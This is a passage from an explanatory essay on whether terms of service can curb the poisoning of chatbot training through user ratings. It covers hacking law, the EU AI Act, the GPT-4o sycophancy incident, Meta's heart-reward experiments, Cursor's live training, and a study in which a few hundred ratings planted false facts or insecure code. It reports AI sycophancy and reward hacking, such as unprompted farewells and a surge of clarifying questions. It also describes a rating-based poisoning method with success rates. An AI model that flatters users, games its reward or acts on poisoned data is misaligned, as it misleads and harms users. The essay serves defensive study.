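None of OpenEvidence's three lawsuits had tested its terms in court by late 2025. OpenEvidence dropped the first after Doximity bought Pathway, intending to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It then settled with Veracity, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported. In the remaining suit, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September, and two rivals accused OpenEvidence in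 November of using the courts for a smear campaign, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

OpenEvidence sued competitors, which fits Henderson and Lemley's prediction that companies would enforce their anti-competitive terms long before the more socially useful ones. Anthropic has plenty of evidence against its competitors, but it doesn't appear to have sued any of the laboratories it accuses of copying Claude.

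### When breaking the terms is also hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, creates criminal offences and lets some victims sue. One provision covers people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation, or who "exceed" the access they have. For years, many courts thought that users exceeded their access by doing something the website's owner had forbidden, which gave terms of service nearly the force of criminal law.

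The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but he was entitled to use the database. The Court held that people exceed their access when they enter a part of a system that is off limits to them, not when they use a permitted part for a bad purpose. It worried that the broader reading would make criminals of people who break ordinary website rules. A user who submits false ratings is in much the same position as the sergeant, because the thumbs icon is open to every user.

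Coming back after a ban is riskier. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that breaking an AI company's terms generally isn't enough for liability under the CFAA, but that using false accounts or misrepresented credentials to get around a cut-off could be. He cites a case in which people got past the login of a public state website by entering other people's credentials. The comparison isn't exact, because the seller would be using new accounts of his own. Still, a company has a reason to notify him clearly that he may no longer use the service, since any accounts he opened afterwards would look much more like unauthorized access than his first sixty did.

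The CFAA's separate provision on damage may fit poisoning better. It applies to anyone who knowingly transmits information and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A private company can usually sue if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and restoring the system. The hypothetical repair bill of $200,000 would easily qualify.

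This provision doesn't depend on unauthorised access. In 2011 the Sixth Circuit considered a claim by Pulte Homes, a housebuilder, against a union whose supporters had flooded the company with calls and emails. The court rejected the access claim because anyone may phone or email a company. It allowed the damage claim because the calls and emails had reduced Pulte's ability to use its own systems. Someone who uses a rating button to do harm might therefore be liable even if the button is open to everyone.

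The seller would reply that nothing stopped working, that the log accurately records what he clicked, and that the company's own engineers then decided to train on it. The company would answer that a dataset full of faked approval has lost the integrity that matters for training. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court gave the corruption of files as an example of the harm that the Act's definitions cover. Both sides could cite this example, since the seller could argue that a corrupted file is one that no longer opens, while the company could argue that the term might include a model that now recommends his remedy.

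The seller's intent would also be in dispute, because he wanted more sales and might honestly believe that recommending his remedy improved the model. Organisers who publicly ask people to ruin a chatbot would find it much harder to argue that they meant no damage. The taxpayers who mark down unwelcome answers intend no damage, so the provision doesn't cover them. No court seems to have decided whether false ratings can cause damage under the CFAA. Because the CFAA is also a criminal statute, judges may hesitate to interpret it broadly.

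British law looks more favourable to the company. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act to a computer with the intention of impairing a program's operation or the reliability of data. False ratings make data less reliable. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer, the court held that the owner of an email server consents to receiving ordinary messages, but not messages meant to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could make the same argument about ratings, and the terms of service would help to show what the company had consented to. Apparently no one has brought such a prosecution either.

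American companies can also bring an older claim, for interference with their property. California's Supreme Court limited this claim in *Intel v. Hamidi*, where a former employee had sent critical emails to Intel's staff. Intel lost because the emails upset people without harming the computers. Poisoned ratings don't harm the servers either, so the claim would succeed only if a court treated the trained model as property that the ratings had damaged.

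### What terms do without a lawsuit

A company can delete an account without asking a judge, and Henderson and Lemley accept that terms are easier to enforce this way than in court. They also cite Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should keep to contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. Business users, such as the sleep-remedy seller, may obey to avoid an expensive dispute that they would probably win. A lawyer's letter that costs a few hundred dollars and mentions the CFAA might stop him, partly because nobody can tell him with confidence that the company would lose.

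Newman and Sawicki (2026) argue in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that AI companies can use terms of service to settle legal questions in their own favour, by altering rights, shifting risks and costs, and eliminating entire causes of action. This is compatible with the mirage argument, because a clause that limits a company's liability works very differently from one that restricts a user. If a customer wastes money on the remedy because the chatbot recommended it, the company can cite its terms in defence without identifying anyone or proving what changed the model. Where consumer law allows such a limit, the terms may be more effective at protecting the company from claims by victims of poisoning than at preventing the poisoning itself.

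Software can also make a rule harder to break. At a 2024 privacy conference, the head of Guardrails AI argued that limits on how people use generative AI need active technical enforcement (Andrews, *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*). For example, a limit on how many ratings each account can give restricts the seller whether or not he has read the terms.

### The cost to honest researchers

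Like Davidson and colleagues, Henderson and Lemley worry that broad terms discourage honest research, and they add that bad actors ignore such terms anyway. They point to Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models, which bans deliberate attempts to bypass safety measures and makes no exception for researchers. They write that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results.

As a remedy, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules for disclosing problems. Companies would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, with some independent check on who qualifies. This protection matters because a ban, like a lawsuit, can end a project.

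The US government has offered researchers a little protection. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing. Researchers also asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. The office decided they didn't need one, because that law doesn't forbid getting round a chatbot's safeguards.

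Research on poisoning needs tighter limits than most of this work. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving a bad answer sees that answer himself, whereas false ratings on a live service could affect everyone who uses the next model. A sensible safe harbour would require the researcher to agree in advance on a harmless target, such as a preference for an invented word, and to give the company a list of the ratings to delete before training. Better still, the company could run the test on a copy of its training system. Either way, there is a strong case for allowing the research, because without it outsiders have to trust the company's account of how easily users can corrupt its models.

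### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep them accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime, regardless of what users have promised. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The security measures must also include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

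The article applies only to high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications, marking students and judging creditworthiness, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk. It is also unclear whether a system retrained in batches "continues to learn", since each released version stays fixed until the next replaces it. The duty on data poisoning applies to high-risk systems whether or not they continue to learn.

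Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the large chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Providers generally have to document where their training data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. These duties are less specific about poisoning than Article 15, but they already apply to the companies that train on the most conversations.

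Terms of service could count as one of a provider's organisational measures, but they wouldn't satisfy Article 15 on their own, because it calls for technical solutions against poisoning. The Act's rules on managing risk also require the provider of a high-risk system to consider misuse that it can reasonably foresee, so it can't dismiss a risk by forbidding the conduct that creates it. It must first reduce the risk through design, then add controls for what remains, and finally give information to the organisations that use the system.

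### American and British guidance

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 15, but its consumer protection law does limit how companies acquire training data. In February 2024, as Andrews notes, the Federal Trade Commission warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of people's data could be unlawful. This law protects users from the company but leaves the company to judge the quality of its data.

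In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued guidance on AI data security. It lists maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, alongside the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data a system receives. It recommends tracking where data came from, using cryptographic checks to detect tampering, restricting access and looking for anomalies before training.

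Some of these measures would do little against false ratings. A cryptographic check can prove that nobody altered a thumbs-up after the seller clicked it, but not that the rating was honest. Tracking the source and looking for anomalies are more useful, because they might reveal sixty accounts praising the same obscure brand. The guidance also suggests asking dataset suppliers for assurances that their data is free of known tampering. A supplier with a reputation and a large contract to protect has more reason to keep such a promise than an anonymous chatbot user does.

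The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, deals with user feedback more directly. It tells developers to check and clean their data and inputs, and to do so again whenever they revise a model in response to feedback. It also tells operators to examine their logs for signs of poisoning. The code is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no law. It asks operators to tell users how their data will be used and to give them guidance on appropriate use. This is the closest any of this official advice comes to relying on terms, but the code still asks developers to check data from users who received that guidance.

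## GPT-4o in April 2025: harm from users who broke no rule

In April 2025, ordinary ChatGPT users helped make GPT-4o worse by clicking thumbs-up on answers they liked, as OpenAI had invited them to do. They broke no rule, unlike the sleep-remedy seller, who opened fake accounts, and BlenderBot's trolls, who broke a promise.

On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for almost a year. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model flattered people. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts of the incident. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By Sunday OpenAI could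 see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI changed

In preference tuning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Among other changes, it also used fresher data and changed how ChatGPT uses memory (what it retains about a user from earlier chats). OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

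OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that all of them may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It said the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account reports that OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

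The two accounts differ slightly on how OpenAI used thumbs ratings. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned thumbs ratings as one of its normal teaching methods. The second describes a reward based on thumbs ratings as an addition. Both can be true if the ratings had previously entered training by another route.

Users' approval was shaping GPT-4o before April. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposted a Wall Street Journal report on a method that OpenAI's staff called "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, OpenAI showed a ChatGPT user two answers and asked which was better, then trained the model to produce the kind of answer users chose. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected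 on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, according to people who worked on it.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

The update's results on OpenAI's fixed pre-release tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everybody else's, and the group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update.

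The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and gave a similar account. Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled them after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's summary of the Times report adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success.

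The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which are much the same kinds of approval the model had been trained to win. If a model trained to get thumbs-ups then gets more of them, that shows the training worked, but not whether thumbs-ups were a sensible target.

It is hard to estimate how much harm the update did in the few days it was in use. The most serious reports concern GPT-4o over a longer period. Some people came to believe they were talking to God or to a conscious machine, and families have sued OpenAI over suicides. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT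 understood them as no person ever had. So the April update can't be the only cause. OpenAI and some others think it is still unclear to what extent chatbots cause such crises.

Many users sincerely liked GPT-4o. When OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about its colder tone that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

### How extra weight can reverse a ranking

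A small example with invented numbers shows what can happen when a company gives more weight to users' approval. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about their taxes. A frank answer explains that they owe $900, and a comforting one suggests that they probably owe nothing. The primary reward model, which cares about accuracy, gives the frank answer 0.9 and the comforting one 0.5. A second reward model predicts how much users will like each answer, and gives them 0.4 and 0.9. Training combines the two:

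score = (1 − w) × primary + w × liked

| Weight on liking (w) | Frank answer | Comforting answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If the frank answer leads by g on the primary score and trails by h on liking, the comforting answer gets the higher combined score once w exceeds g / (g + h). With these figures, the threshold is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

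The threshold is much lower when the primary model scores two answers almost equally. If both are accurate and one merely praises the user more, g might be 0.05 and h might be 0.5, and a weight of just over 0.09 is enough for the flattering answer to score higher overall. A modest weight can therefore change a model's tone while it still gets the tax bill right, which may be why OpenAI's testers noticed the tone first.

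Changes that look harmless separately can also combine to reverse the result. With the liking signal weighted at 0.3, the frank answer wins comfortably. If an unrelated change lowers its primary score from 0.9 to 0.7, it still wins by 0.70 to 0.50 without the liking signal. With both changes, it loses by 0.61 to 0.62, which engineers would miss if they tested each change alone.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

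Meta has tested, on live users, chatbots trained with different weights on heart reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a Meta AI reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on that prediction, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

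| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its makers didn't intend. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends happily, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one, and training on hearts taught the chatbot to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight said goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking, and it answered one user's gibberish with a string of farewells. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

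Users had given a heart to only about one reply in a thousand before, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Meta's training produced that increase by making the chatbot's tone more bubbly in general, including in conversations where nobody would have left a heart either way.

Safety scores also fell. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model gave lower scores to some valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried using a safety classifier to remove the examples responsible, but it barely helped. They kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Filtering probably failed because disliking a refusal is a normal reaction, so there was no small group of unusual ratings to remove.

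### Noise averages out and bias doesn't

Sincere ratings contain both noise and bias. Noise is random variation, such as one person clicking thumbs-up on an answer that another would ignore. Bias pushes many people's ratings in the same direction for a reason unrelated to quality. Suppose half of all raters approve of a certain kind of answer. With 100 ratings, the measured share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points through chance. With 10,000, it will be off by about half a point. But if a friendly farewell raises an answer's approval by 10 points, collecting more ratings won't shrink that effect.

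Meta encountered both while building chat models for the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of these models. Meta tested the first seven mostly in-house and released the other eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. It trained new versions partly on conversations with real users. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people chat with the characters and how much. Seven of the eight public versions did so in week-long A/B tests.

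Noisy labels did surprisingly little damage. In one experiment, three trained annotators judged the same pairs of replies. The researchers trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on one annotator's verdict, chosen at random, for every pair. In testing, both models predicted unanimous verdicts correctly about 71% of the time.

Bias was a bigger problem. Nie and colleagues found four reasons not to train a chatbot directly on its users' reactions:

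- Users tend to skip the thumbs icon when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, and click it when they get the final answer. A reward model trained on their clicks prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the ends of conversations, where people and chatbots exchange thanks and good wishes. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
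- A rating often reflects how the user felt about earlier replies and not just the latest one.

This can happen even when users are honest and careful. Someone who has enjoyed a long chat may sincerely click thumbs-up on the final "good night", but training on that click raises the reward model's score for the farewell rather than for the chat that earned it.

The chatbot also picked up bad habits from its training conversations, not just from ratings. In another test, the researchers removed every emoji from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training, because the earlier turns of those conversations were full of them.

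### What went wrong in version 12

Meta's main reward model predicted trained annotators' preferences. To check progress, the researchers measured how often reward models scored a new version's replies above its predecessor's. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from the public but only 43.7% on conversations from inside the company. When Meta tested version 12 on users, the number of people engaging barely changed and the amount they chatted fell by 2.9%. The version also used too many emojis.

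The researchers concluded that training had led version 12 to produce replies unlike those the reward model had learned to judge, so its high scores meant little. This can also happen with annotators' ratings, so version 12 doesn't prove that feedback from users is worse. In response, Meta now considers a win rate of about 60% ideal and looks for a fault when the rate exceeds 65%, whereas OpenAI had taken unusually good numbers as a reason to release.

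The researchers also restricted how they use the public's reactions because of version 12's failure and the four biases. Meta's models write several candidate replies to each prompt, a set of scores ranks them, and the best one goes into the next training set if it scores high enough. The ranking includes extra scores for how likely the user is to give a thumbs-up and to continue the conversation. A biased score can therefore only affect which reply is selected from those the models were already likely to write.

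This is safer than optimizing a model for the signal without limit, but it doesn't remove the bias. Han and colleagues' chatbot also learned from the best of four candidates, and it still learned to say goodbye too often over roughly 10,000 training steps. The number of rounds a company runs and the other factors in the ranking probably matter more than the ranking itself.

Meta's 65% limit might not have stopped the GPT-4o update either. Version 12 was easy to recognise as a failure because people used it less, but a flattering model that people use more would look like a success on every measure Meta was trying to improve.

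### Praise for harmful answers

People also give feedback in words, by writing "great job" or by repeating a question that the chatbot misunderstood. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such feedback in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people test chatbots against each other, and WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats.

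Praise was rare, while complaints and corrections became frequent later in a conversation. In both LMSYS and WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS were attempts to get around the model's safeguards, in which users complimented it to encourage it to go further. But in WildChat, the prompts that led to praise also had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were thanking the model for doing a difficult task well.

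The difference in toxicity was small, and the researchers used a language model to find the praise. When checked against hand-labelled conversations, the model correctly sorted only 55% of messages into praise, complaint or neither. The examples still show that users can sincerely approve of responses that an AI model should not be trained to give.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to imitate praised answers and avoid criticised ones. Vicuna's score on a benchmark of hard questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. Mistral started much lower and improved, particularly with WildChat. The source of the feedback seems to have mattered, though two small models are weak evidence.

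This is the only part of the evidence that a prohibition would cover. Many companies ban attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so some of these users broke the terms when they wrote the prompt, although their praise broke no rule. A company could reasonably discard the ratings from such conversations, but that would solve only a small part of the problem, since most people who dislike refusals never try to get around the safeguards.

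### A new version every five hours

Programmers give a different kind of feedback because they can usually find out whether an answer works. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on programmers' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases it again. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the retrained model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

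Composer often has to call a tool, for example to open a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model got no penalty for making one on a task it would probably have failed. Training reinforced such calls until Cursor began counting them as failures.

In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. A risky edit could lose points but a question couldn't, so the model asked more and more clarifying questions and wrote less code. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs data, by contrast, discouraged clarifying questions. Ordinary user behaviour can lead a model to ask more questions or fewer, depending on how the company scores that behaviour.

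In both cases the mistakes were in Cursor's scoring, not in the data users supplied, and its engineers could correct them without asking users to do anything.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real people trying to get work done will object. This is convincing for code that doesn't run, but less so for flattery, which many people enjoy and few will report. They add that a model must improve as its reward rises if the reward captures what users want, and the incident at OpenAI shows how important that condition is.

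Because Cursor releases new versions so quickly, a bad one may last only a few hours. But OpenAI needed about three days to recognise that its update had failed, and in that time a company releasing every five hours could put out 14 versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

### Could a rule for users have prevented it?

No existing clause would have helped OpenAI, because the people who liked flattering answers broke no rule and there was no violation to detect or punish. The same is true of the taxpayers who mark down unwelcome answers.

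A new clause wouldn't have done much better. OpenAI could have required users to approve only of answers that are accurate and good for them. But a user whose business plan ChatGPT has just called brilliant may well believe it, and a thumbs-up would then comply with the clause. OpenAI could enforce the clause only if it already knew which plans were bad, in which case it wouldn't need the ratings.

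Guidance might help a little. A line beside the thumbs icon could ask people to rate whether the answer was correct, not whether it was pleasant. Or the company could ask a week later whether the advice had turned out well. OpenAI made a similar promise in its first account, saying it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These measures change the feedback the company asks for, but users who ignore them break no rule.

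No prohibition on users could have helped, but rules that OpenAI set for itself could have. OpenAI decided to add a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, chose its weight, and released the model despite testers' doubts. A rule could have governed each of those decisions.

### Rules for the company

After the incident, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

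The sycophancy test would probably have made the most difference, and it isn't hard to build. Developers ask a model the same question many times, vary the opinion the user expresses, and count how often the answer changes to match. The test doesn't depend on whether anybody enjoyed the answer, so a model that users like very much can still fail it.

The rule on testers' doubts might not have been enough in April, because the testers hadn't identified sycophancy and a manager could have dismissed their unease as a matter of style. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues for giving expert testers a veto unless someone can persuade them to lift it. A veto would delay some good updates, since people are often uneasy about change, as the reaction to GPT-5 showed. But delays would hurt OpenAI much less than another release like this one. A veto also covers faults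 that nobody has written a test for.

Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. He quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, and Emmett Shear, who thinks that a model trained to maximise any signal from users will end up manipulating them. OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. BlenderBot's results support this, since a reward model trained only on the public's feedback did nearly as well as one that also learned from paid judges. A complete ban on using ratings as a reward would waste useful information about faulty answers. It seems better to follow Meta, which makes trained annotators the main source of reward and lets users' reactions influence only the ranking.

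A company could also ignore ratings from conversations on subjects prone to sycophancy when it trains a model, while still answering questions on those subjects. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where agreement is pleasant and mistakes are hard to see. Anthropic figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026 show a similar pattern. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, well above the rates for other subjects. Ignoring these ratings wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, which has other sources too. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

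A company can drop rules of this kind whenever it wants, and users' approval is commercially valuable. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user signals had given daily use a "wow" bump. In December 2025, with Google catching up, Altman told his staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena. OpenAI says it has adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balances them with expert review. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish how it weights its rewards.

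## Experiments in which a few hundred ratings change a model

A great many people gave the ratings that helped make GPT-4o more flattering, and they weren't trying to change it. Someone who wants one particular change, such as a recommendation for his own product, might need far fewer ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, from MIT and IBM, tested how few in *LLM Hypnosis*, which they first posted in July 2025 and have since revised.

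In most earlier work on poisoned feedback, the attacker could write both the prompt and the answer that went into the training data. Hillel and colleagues' attacker, like an ordinary chatbot user, can only write prompts and rate the answers the model writes.

### Why the effect spreads to ordinary questions

Unprompted, a model seldom produces the false statement that the attacker wants to reward, so the attacker writes an artificial request that the model might answer with either a true statement or a false one. The attacker then rates the false replies positively and the true ones negatively.

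Approval can reinforce the false reply only if the model sometimes gives it, and has little effect if the model already gives it every time. The two small models in the study gave the false reply 47% and 68% of the time. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5, which the researchers tested only on this step, gave it 43% of the time, so greater ability doesn't seem to prevent the first part of the attack.

The same parameters produce a model's replies to the artificial request and to an ordinary question, so training that makes a false statement more likely in reply to one tends to make it more likely in reply to the other. This effect should be larger when the two prompts have more in common. The results fit this, because the attack worked better when the artificial request also contained the ordinary question.

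### Two hundred bad records in two thousand

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a freely downloadable model with seven billion parameters, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size. Most experiments used 2,000 training records, 200 from the simulated attacker and 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The training method, KTO, uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers to train the model directly, without a reward model.

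The attacker tried to make the model treat invented animals as real, repeat false financial news (such as a 9% fall in US share prices in one day), or write code that skips a standard security check. The researchers asked the trained model ordinary questions. Some were multiple choice, with one sound option and one the attacker wanted, and others were open-ended. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers, and its judgments matched the researchers' in every case they reviewed.

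| Attacker's aim | Bad records | Type of question | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 200 in 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt |
| False financial news | 200 in 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 among 10,000 clean ones | Multiple choice | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 in 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
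| Insecure code | 200 in 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |

Without the attack, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal only 5% of the time. Guessing between two options would give that answer half the time, so a rise to 51% might only mean that the model no longer distinguished the true option from the false one. The 65% figure is harder to explain by guessing.

The results for financial news are stronger. With no bad records in its training data, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time, since small models are unreliable on such questions. The attack raised that rate well above chance, and the rate was still 73% when only about 1% of the records were bad.

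The insecure code is the most worrying result in practice because it appeared in answers to open-ended requests. Programmers ask chatbots for code this way, rather than asking them to choose between a safe version and an unsafe one, and many would copy the answer without noticing the missing check.

None of this noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. After the attack with invented animals, its score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%. A company that tested only general ability before release would have seen nothing wrong.

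### Where the attack failed

The invented animals and false news mostly failed to appear when the model was asked open-ended questions, which are what most people ask chatbots. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 records, with up to 40% of them bad. Even with 2,000 bad records in 5,000, the model's answers reverted to what it had learned earlier. In a preliminary test with 5,000 bad records in 10,000, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that a large enough attack would eventually work. That may be right, but letting one attacker supply half the training data would itself be a more serious failure by the company.

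The attacker's limited powers seem to explain much of this failure. In a separate experiment, the researchers put false statements directly into the training data as approved answers to ordinary questions. When 200 of the 2,000 records were of this kind, the model repeated the falsehoods in 93% of open-ended answers. So preference tuning can teach a model false facts, but a user who has to work through an artificial request is much less effective. That limit protects the model, and it comes from the product's design rather than its terms of service.

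Insecure code was different, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write it. The attack only had to make one existing behavior more common than another, whereas making the model treat a new animal as real meant overriding what it had learned in training, that no such animal exists. If they're right, the sleep-remedy seller has one of the easier tasks, because the chatbot already mentions his brand now and then and he wants it to do so more often.

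The effect was also much smaller under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of approved and rejected answers. The attacker's answer appeared in 5% of open-ended replies. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple choice, but don't make clear whether that is the rate or the increase. They call the effects under the two methods comparable, but KTO's figures from the same data were far higher, at 51% and 65%.

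A later experiment suggests a reason for the gap. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the pairs were bad. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in about 99% of those pairs, yet the attack had only limited success on new prompts. DPO rewards a model for preferring one answer to another, and a model can do that without becoming likely to give either. Suppose a false answer has a 0.1% chance of appearing and the true one has a 5% chance. If training cuts the true answer's chance to 0.05%, the model prefers the false answer but still gives it only once in a thousand replies.

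Theory also gives some reason for doubt. Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds bad preference data may need a large amount of it, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The same paper describes attacks that need only a small, carefully chosen set of records, but these work by reversing judgements already in the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses this kind of attack. A dishonest employee or contractor might be able to reverse existing judgements, but a chatbot user can only add his own ratings.

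Finally, Hillel and colleagues assembled the rating records themselves, without anyone clicking a thumbs icon, and trained small models on every record. They didn't test a commercial system, and they acknowledge that such systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. If a company trains on only one rated conversation in fifty, an attacker needs about 5,000 ratings to get 100 into the training data. Companies may also use ratings less directly than KTO does, as Meta does when it lets users' reactions influence only the ranking of candidate replies.

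### The same number for a dataset of any size

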